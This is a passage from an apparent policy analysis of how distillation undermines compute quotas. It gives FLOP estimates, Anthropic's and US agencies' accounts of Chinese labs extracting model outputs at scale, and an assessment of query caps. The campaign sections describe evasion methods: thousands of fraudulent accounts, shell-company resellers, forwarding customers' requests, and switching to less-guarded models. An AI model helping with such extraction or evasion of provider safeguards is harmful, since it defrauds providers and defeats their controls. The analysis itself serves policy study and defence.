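The state's developers pretrain a student with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which makes it somewhat larger than DeepSeek-V3 on both counts:

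$$6 \times (5\times10^{10}) \times (2\times10^{13}) = 6\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

They then collect 150 million exchanges with the provider's model, at 5,000 tokens each. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns it described in February 2026, so this is more than nine times as many. The collection comes to $7.5\times10^{11}$ tokens, and one training pass over it costs

$$6 \times (5\times10^{10}) \times (7.5\times10^{11}) \approx 2.3\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

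This is under 4% of the compute used for pretraining and about 0.2% of the annual quota. Five passes would use about 1.1% of the quota.

If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, writing the answers costs

$$2 \times (5\times10^{11}) \times (7.5\times10^{11}) = 7.5\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The teacher uses over three times as much compute as the student, all of it from the provider's quota. The provider state in the opening example had about $3\times10^{28}$ FLOP a year, and the teacher would use one part in 40,000 of that. Neither state would notice the distillation in its compute accounts, and a recipient that ran an open-weight teacher of this size on its own chips would still use less than 1% of its quota.

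The ratio of distillation compute to pretraining compute does not depend on the student's size, because the factor $6N$ appears in both calculations and cancels, leaving the ratio of the two token counts. A developer would have to collect trillions of tokens of answers before training on them took nearly as much compute as pretraining.

The same numbers show why limits on individual training runs would miss distillation. The pretraining run is six times the $10^{24}$ FLOP threshold in an agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, while the fine-tuning run is less than a quarter of it. How a treaty should count such runs is also a legal question.

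### What developers have reported

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the model's full training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. Pretraining took 96% of that, and extending the model to longer texts took most of the rest. Post-training, which included distilling reasoning skills from DeepSeek's own R1 series, took 5,000 hours, or 0.2%. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total came to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

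The $294,000 reported for R1 is the cost of adding reasoning skills to V3, a model that had already cost nearly $6 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* takes the figure from material published in 2025 with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and used another 5,000 GPU hours to create fine-tuning data. That is about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

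Training R1-Zero, which used only reinforcement learning, took about 20 times as many GPU hours as creating the fine-tuning data. The Chinese company MiniMax spent still more on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 chips for three weeks at a cost of $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

| Work | Starting point | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
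| Apertus-70B, full training | none | about 6,000,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, full training | none | 2,788,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | MiniMax's own pretrained model | about 258,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data | DeepSeek-V3 | about 147,000 |
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B, adaptation | Llama 70B | about 76,000 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 59,000 answers | Qwen 32B | 394 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 1,000 answers | Qwen 32B | 7 |

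These developers used different chips (H800, H200 and H100), but all are from the same Nvidia generation, so the hours are roughly comparable. Only the last two rows cover models trained on answers from another company's API. By selecting the answers carefully, Muennighoff and colleagues used 98% less compute with almost no effect on accuracy. Even their longer run was small compared with pretraining. By the formula, pretraining a model of that size takes about $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP per trillion tokens, over a hundred times what the run's 394 chip-hours could supply at peak.

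Distillation can also reduce the compute needed for pretraining, but only for a developer that can see the teacher's full probabilities. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) trained three small models, of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, to match the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The training used 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher's own pretraining. The paper computed the teacher's probabilities once and reused them for all three students. It reports that running the teacher over the text took $1.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP and training the students took $3.0\times10^{22}$. The total is just under 12% of the $3.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP it reports for pretraining the teacher.

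The study's figures are all about half of what the formulas predict, as we would expect if it counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two. The difference doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but it would matter to states that had agreed on a quota without defining an operation.

Leading developers now train on a much larger scale. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A recipient with an annual quota of $10^{26}$ FLOP could not match Grok-3's training compute even if it used the whole year's quota on one run. The student in the worked example would have less than a sixteenth of Grok-3's training compute,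 and distillation would have to make up the difference.

### Starting from a published model

In the worked example, pretraining the base model takes 96% of the compute the recipient uses to build its student. The recipient can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Qwen. DeepSeek has also published V3's weights. This reduces the compute the recipient needs from about $6.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP to $2.3\times10^{23}$, or 0.2% of its quota.

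Llama-SEA-LION is a real example of this saving, although its developers aimed to improve the model's command of regional languages. They continued Llama's pretraining on 200 billion tokens, then trained it on 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, about 4.5 million of them in Southeast Asian languages. This took about 1.3% of the GPU hours that Apertus-70B, a Swiss model of the same size, needed to train from scratch. A related model with 9 billion parameters, built from Google's open-weight Gemma, took 1,350 GPU hours on eight chips.

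Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a good target for regulation because chips are physical, countable and made by few suppliers. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Distillation and open-weight release both turn compute, which can be controlled, into data or models that can't be. Anyone holding the answers or the weights can then use the result without repeating the developer's computation.

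Open-weight models weaken a quota but do not make it useless, because a published model gives the recipient only what its developer chose to release, at the quality of that date. If signatories restricted the release of weights above some capability level, the recipient would have to pretrain its own base model or use an older one. The pretraining part of the quota would then limit the recipient's developers again. A quota that ignores open-weight releases probably cannot limit distillation much.

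### The parts of a quota that still bind

A quota constrains an activity when doing more of it means doing noticeably less of something else. The table below adds three activities to the worked example, all for the student with 50 billion active parameters. The reinforcement-learning row assumes that the developers reuse all 150 million questions as tasks and have the student make 16 attempts at each, which is probably far more than they would need. The serving rows assume that 50 million people each exchange 20,000 tokens a day with the model.

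| Activity over a year | FLOP | Share of a $10^{26}$ quota |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 150 million exchanges | $2.3\times10^{23}$ | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same questions | $4.8\times10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Pretraining the base model | $6\times10^{24}$ | 6% |
| Serving 50 million people with the student | $3.7\times10^{25}$ | 37% |
| Serving them with a model of the teacher's size | $3.7\times10^{26}$ | 365% |

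Serving the population takes by far the most compute, and would take more if people had agents working for them all day. The two serving rows also show that distillation saves compute after training. A student one tenth the teacher's size takes one tenth as much compute to run, so a recipient without enough compute to serve a model of the teacher's size could still serve the student. Hinton and colleagues developed distillation to make models easier to serve, and a quota makes this benefit more valuable.

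An access offer eases the limit on inference even if nobody copies the model. If the provider's model answers the population's queries, the recipient gets back 37% of its quota in this example, enough to pretrain the student six times. The freed compute could matter more for domestic development than the small amount of compute needed to train on saved answers. A government that feared losing access might still reserve part of its quota to run its own models.

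A quota in FLOP also measures inference worse than any other activity. Epoch AI's *Publications* list for November 2026 includes an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's new index of inference capacity covers memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. A recipient could therefore serve more people within the same FLOP limit by choosing its chips well, which would loosen the limit over time unless the signatories revised it.

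The quota constrains reinforcement learning less in this example, about as much as it constrains pretraining. But compute use could grow quickly, because it rises in proportion to the length of each attempt, the number of attempts per question and the size of the student. The 5% figure also understates the burden on a recipient with few chips, because the student spends much of the time generating text, which leaves hardware idle. Access to a stronger model might shorten this stage by supplying well-designed tasks and reliable scores, but the student must still generate its own attempts on domestic chips.

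The compute used for experiments is the hardest part to estimate. DeepSeek left experiments out of its cost figure for V3, and before training R1 its researchers tested their methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. A distiller can skip some of this work, since the teacher's answers already reflect what its developer learned from failed attempts. But developers who want to surpass the teacher need compute to test ideas of their own. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which gives some idea of the scale at which leading companies operate. That sum covers serving customers as well as research, so it can't be compared directly with V3's $5.6 million, which paid for one final training run.

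All the activities in the table except serving a teacher-sized model would together use just under half of the quota. The quota would therefore limit distillation far less than it would limit an attempt to lead in AI. A state with this much compute could run a respectable AI programme built on distillation, but it could not train a model on the scale of the current leaders or run as many experiments as they do.

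### How efficiency spreads capability

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better hardware and algorithms that help in thinking about how long such a constraint lasts. Under the access effect, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, the same spending buys a better model.

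In one account of how AI capabilities spread, a company that spends heavily to lead the field is the first to train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, a smaller company can do the same, and eventually so can an individual. By then the leader has used the same improvements to build something better, so the capability spreads but the three stay in the same order.

A smaller quota therefore delays the recipient. Suppose the recipient has a tenth of the provider's compute, both states use the same algorithms, and the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition. The recipient then reaches the provider's present level after $9\log_2 10 \approx 30$ months. The rate for language models may be higher or lower.

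Distillation shortens the wait. If good answers from the teacher are worth as much to the recipient as multiplying its compute by $m$, the delay becomes

$$9\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{10}{m}\right)\ \text{months}$$

With $m=3$ it falls to about 16 months, and with $m=10$ it disappears. No one has measured $m$ for a state that queries a leading model through an API, and it surely varies by skill. It would be large for a narrow skill that developers can cover with a few thousand examples, and perhaps close to 1 for broad factual knowledge.

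Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that every actor benefits equally from better efficiency. When they relax this assumption, most of the adjustments favour the leaders, who keep their best algorithms secret, design their own chips and increase their spending faster than others. Distillation instead favours the followers, because the student's developers gain from the answers while the teacher's developers learn nothing from text that their own model wrote. The teacher's developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but this does not raise the best performance they can offer.

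How much the shorter delay matters depends on the capability. In some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, better performance eventually stops being useful, and followers catch up whatever their quota. In direct contests, such as financial trading, a small lead may be worth a great deal, so a student that trails its teacher slightly could still lose. For dangerous capabilities, what matters most is whether the recipient's model reaches the level at which it can do serious harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the time before others reach that level to build defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities first. Distillation would leave leaders less time to do this.

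### Does extraction itself need advanced chips?

Anthropic argues that limits on compute are still useful when developers can distill. In its February 2026 account of distillation campaigns against Claude, it said that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". On this view, restricting chips limits both direct training and how much a developer can distill. Anthropic supports export controls, and it gives no figures for the compute that distillation requires.

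The arithmetic supports the claim for only some of the activities called "extraction". Sending queries and saving the answers takes the distiller almost no computing power. Fine-tuning on the answers takes some, but not much. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when pretraining V3, about $3.4\times10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, the 150 million exchanges in the worked example would need about 180,000 GPU hours. Scaling up from the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues gives about 330,000, if their examples were of similar length. A thousand chips could do the job in one to two weeks. To prevent that, a quota would have to be so small that it would also stop most ordinary uses of AI.

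But a developer who wants to build a competitor to the teacher benefits from the tasks and grades that the campaigns collected from Claude only if it runs reinforcement learning on its own chips. It also needs a strong base model and enough compute to serve users. Anthropic is right that chips still matter for such a developer, and the worked example suggests that most of the compute goes to these other steps.

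Distillation would strain compute budgets, mainly the provider's, if the recipient's developers replaced all 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text with the teacher's writing. They would need four billion exchanges, and the provider would use $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to generate them, over three times the compute used to pretrain the student. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $200 million. The provider would have ample opportunity to notice a customer on that scale. The 150 million exchanges would cost $7.5 million at the same price, which a state could easily afford.

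Chip limits therefore affect distillation mostly through the base model, the reinforcement learning that follows, and the number of people the recipient can serve. They do little to stop a state from collecting a model's answers and training on them, so a provider that wanted to limit this would have to control the queries.

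## The accusations against Chinese developers and how much distillation helped them

No state has yet accepted a smaller compute quota in return for model access, so the closest evidence comes from developers who allegedly took access without such a bargain. Since January 2025, American AI companies, and later the US government, have accused Chinese developers of collecting answers from American models in bulk, against the owners' terms and often through false accounts. These accusations are fairly good evidence of how many answers a determined developer can collect, but much weaker evidence of how much those answers improved its models.

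### The accusations in order

The dispute began with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, its debut cut Nvidia's market value by roughly $600 billion in a single day. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on training, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. That month, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model. If so, DeepSeek's costs were low partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of the work.

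DeepSeek responded to the accusations during peer review of its R1 paper, and *Nature* published the exchange with the reviewers alongside the paper in September 2025. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that its base model, V3, had trained on text from the web, including any AI-generated text already posted there. The denial therefore doesn't rule out that V3 learned from ChatGPT's answers indirectly. The 2023 imitation experiments showed that a developer can gather tens of thousands of those answers from public websites without querying the model, and nobody knows how much of V3's training text was of this kind.

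OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all complained about distillation within weeks of each other in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo about it to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed firms based in China, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for wide-scale distillation. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

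On 23 February Anthropic reported far larger numbers, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, whose model had started the argument. Some of DeepSeek's queries asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the company wanted these to teach its own models to avoid those subjects, rather than to make them more capable.

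The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, and said the administration would explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. Lawfare's commentators enjoyed the "governmental fist-shaking" but doubted it would frighten the Chinese labs.

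In June Anthropic told Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic asked Congress to help American labs share information about such threats, close the loopholes through which Chinese labs get advanced chips, and penalise the labs responsible. According to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*, the company said the campaign could speed up China's efforts to reproduce Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the general public. By September Anthropic had still seen no attempt to distil that model directly.

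Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu. It put Alibaba's exchanges between May and July at over 151 million. The report also described several ways developers got answers to questions they hadn't written. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept copies for training. The forwarded material included live credentials for a Russian government database. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

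The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), one of the agencies' examples was Zhipu, which they said had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning skills.

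The US government has threatened more action than it has taken. Bessent warned of sanctions in July. A committee of several agencies reportedly found DeepSeek to be a national security risk, but the Commerce Department held off putting it on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and Alibaba is challenging the listing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have moved faster than the government, agreeing to share information about distillation attempts and making their models harder to copy.

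### The campaign figures

All the counts in the table come from Anthropic. The daily averages are calculated from them.

| Disclosed | Developer | Period of activity | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | – | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million | – | hundreds |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | – | – |
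| February 2026 | all three together | not stated | over 16 million | – | about 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | 640,000 | almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 | over 1,500 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch |
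| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | – |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day stretch |

Adding the two Alibaba figures together would probably count many exchanges twice, because the June letter and the September report both cover 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within that overlap, over 120 million of those in the report would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either the campaign grew very quickly after Anthropic wrote to Congress, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

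Totals are also misleading when they cover different periods. Alibaba's total was 151 million exchanges and DeepSeek's was 12.1 million, but DeepSeek's took place over two weeks. Its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's and a little over four times Zhipu's.

The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research work, such as developing infrastructure for training models. Counts can also be too low, since none includes the transcripts SenseTime bought, which somebody else's customers generated.

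The Alibaba figure happens to match the 150 million exchanges in the previous section's worked example, where fine-tuning on all of them took 0.2% of a strict annual quota. At the 5,000 tokens per exchange assumed there, Alibaba would have collected about 750 billion tokens. But the three agencies mentioned only "billions of tokens" for six companies over nearly two years. The typical exchange may have been much shorter than the example assumes, or the agencies may have been counting something narrower.

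### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign in its February disclosure to a specific lab with high confidence. It used IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users. Anthropic traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

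This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect it. Anthropic's September report lists domain names and an internet address for a network of fraudulent dating apps, which other investigators can look up, but nothing similar for the seven distillation cases. Shared proxy services make the evidence even harder to check. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so any count for one company depends on how Anthropic divided the mixed traffic, and it does not describe how it did so.

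Anthropic also claims that Claude's reasoning was used to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider cannot normally see how another company trains its models, but Anthropic may have seen more than usual because some developers had Claude do the engineering. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

The agencies wrote in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of those models came out too late to be used for either. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but some of the twelve models would still fall outside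 the stated period. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download.

The agencies' account of Moonshot also fits poorly with Anthropic's. They say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic wrote in the same month that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only such attempt it describes is one that Zhipu gave up. Mistakes in a list do not make the central charge false, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which answers trained which model, which one would need to know to judge how much distillation helped.

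The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used both its February disclosure and its June letter to argue for tighter limits on chips. But the disclosures are also embarrassing, because it reflects poorly on a company that a customer it had barred obtained 151 million answers from it.

Chinese researchers' own accounts are the evidence that outsiders can check most easily. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, Alibaba researchers described in April 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it and training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, which helped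 train a smaller model to organise such work. These projects show that collecting American models' output for training is ordinary practice in China and that researchers there saw no need to hide it, but they used older teacher models and don't prove that there was a covert campaign with 151 million exchanges.

### Denials and the law

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory the next day, 9 September. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies extensively distil Chinese models. The spokesperson also objected to the "broad geographical restrictions" in American companies' user agreements and promised countermeasures if Washington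 used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The charge of double standards is partly fair. American researchers do distil Chinese models. A Stanford team led by Muennighoff, for example, used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces to train the second version of its student model. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows this, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict it. The ministry's complaint about geography is harder to dismiss. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer has no authorised way to obtain its answers.

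Distillation itself is legal, so the companies' complaints rest mainly on breach of contract and fraud. The proxy services used false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen account keys. It is unsettled whether copying a model's answers is also theft of intellectual property. American copyright law protects the work of human authors, so it is difficult to claim copyright in a model's answers. Officials have been careful on this point, and Bessent threatened sanctions only for covert campaigns that "cross the line" into theft.

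Anthropic is itself accused of copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO are suing it in two cases, one of which covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, and BMG has filed a third. Anthropic argues that the copying was fair use. Its claim against the Chinese developers is different because it depends on terms of service, not copyright. Still, Anthropic is in an awkward position when it objects to others training on Claude's output while defending its own training on other people's text without permission.

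Most of these legal points would change under a model-access offer. The recipient's users would have real accounts and permission to query the model, so there would be no fraud to prosecute. The provider could rely only on any terms in the agreement about training on the answers.

### How much the answers were worth

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and had an interest in the dispute, and none gave figures.

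The number of exchanges only partly shows how much distillation helped a developer. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would come to about 750 million tokens at 5,000 each, while it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion. It had also used over five times as many examples to distill R1 into its own smaller models. The exchanges Anthropic had counted by then are therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's standing. But a small collection can matter if a developer chooses it well. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a student model's score on a mathematics contest with only 1,000 examples. Token counts can also understate the value of using a model as a grader, because a verdict may take few tokens and still guide a long period of reinforcement learning.

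DeepSeek's own experiments are the best evidence that it did not need to distill a foreign model to develop reasoning. R1-Zero improved greatly at competition mathematics when trained with only simple rules to score its attempts. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that he could not be certain DeepSeek had avoided OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that its method worked well enough without them. He had no stake in either company, so his view is more useful than most in this dispute. His judgement covers R1 in 2025, not the much larger campaigns of 2026.

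The agencies objected to DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million because it left out the true cost of the data acquired through distillation. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, 750 million tokens of answers would have cost $7,500. The objection makes sense only if the cost includes a share of what American companies spent building the teacher models. Including that share is a reasonable way to describe free-riding, but it does not measure how much the student model benefited.

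Access to chips may also explain Chinese developers' progress. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot had much more compute than American export controls were meant to allow, and distillation should not be assumed to explain all the progress that seems too great for a developer under those controls. An analyst named Qian, quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, said that beliefs about how China advanced were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

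### The gap with American models

Chinese models remain behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI analysis that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the leaders. In late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, so the new tests may explain part of the recent widening.

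The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of what a lag of this size could mean. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, about the ratio between DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, should trail by about 30 months if everything else is equal. To cut that to six and a half months, its advantages would have to be worth as much as multiplying its compute by

$$m = \frac{10}{2^{6.5/9}} \approx 6$$

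This is at best an upper bound on the contribution of distillation, because the factor of six also includes the effects of rented chips, good engineering and the research that American and Chinese laboratories publish. The ratio of ten is a guess for current models, and the halving time of nine months comes from image recognition. If Chinese developers had a third of the leaders' compute, the predicted lag would be 14 months and $m$ would be about 2.

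### The delays of November 2026

A better test would be to make distillation harder and see whether Chinese developers slow down. Something like this happened in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards. Zhipu missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work, according to the same Reuters report, as relayed in Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

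These statements deserve some weight because they are against the speakers' interest. A person close to a developer who says that safeguards against distillation have slowed the developer down is also implying that it was distilling and that the answers mattered. That is hard to reconcile with the public denials.

But another cause arrived at almost the same time. Since 19 November, the US has required an export licence for supplying American chips to a data centre abroad if it would give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100 chips. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. Sources told Reuters that if Moonshot lost this access entirely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

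The order of events helps a little to separate the two causes. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this, so it can hardly have caused the first delay, though access to rented chips may have tightened earlier. Reuters' source attributed only the second delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, to the rule, and that delay is a forecast. The first delay may also be due to the model's size. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the base model for GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November, and a model that large can easily run late.

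A limit of 750 chips would hinder pretraining far more than distillation. On that many chips, fine-tuning on the worked example's 150 million exchanges would take 10 to 18 days, while pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU hours, would take about five months. If Moonshot and Zhipu slow down in 2027, the limit's effect on their base models will therefore be a likelier cause than the safeguards. The safeguards' effect will be hard to isolate unless a developer with plenty of domestic chips also slows down. Zhipu could become such a developer, since it has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

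When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot turned to distilling Google's and Meta's latest releases, according to Reuters. A provider state that offered access to one company's well-protected model would gain little from the protection if the recipient could collect similar answers from another company's model.

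## Limits on query volume and on what the model reveals

A compute quota does little to limit distillation, so the provider has to contain it. The provider can cap the number of queries that the recipient's users send, or remove from the answers whatever helps a student model most. Simple arithmetic is enough to test whether caps would work. The evidence on removing information from the answers comes from laboratory experiments with small models and, since October 2026, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements of their own defences.

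### A ceiling on national traffic

Suppose 100 million people in the recipient state each send 10 queries a day, and the agreement caps use at that total of 1 billion. The largest reported distillation campaign, Alibaba's, averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, or 0.16% of the cap. It would fit under the cap if each person sent about one fewer query every two months. Ordinary traffic probably changes by far more than 0.16% between a Sunday and a Monday, so nobody would spot the campaign in the total.

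Counting tokens doesn't help much. If each person exchanges 20,000 tokens a day, as in the earlier serving example, the population uses 2 trillion tokens a day. At 5,000 tokens each, 1.6 million distillation exchanges would use 8 billion tokens, or 0.4% of that daily total.

Small collections are even harder to detect. At this rate, the country sends as many queries in five seconds as Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini for their whole experiment, and it reaches Alibaba's three-month total in under four hours. Even the four billion exchanges that would replace a student model's entire pretraining text would make up only 1.1% of the country's queries if the developers spread them over a year.

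A national ceiling can therefore protect the provider's chips from overuse, but it can't separate distillation from ordinary use. If usage reached the ceiling, the recipient's government would presumably decide whose queries to cut, and a government that wanted the training data would cut other users' queries first. In a state with 5 million users, the same campaign would make up about 3% of the traffic, which is easier to notice but still small.

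### Limits per account and per task

A limit on each account is less promising than it looks because distillers, who need far more answers than one person does, spread their queries over many accounts. The figures in Anthropic's February disclosure average about 670 exchanges per account over whole campaigns. The table compares Alibaba's figures with those for two further cases from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

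| Activity in 2026 | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba on Claude, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
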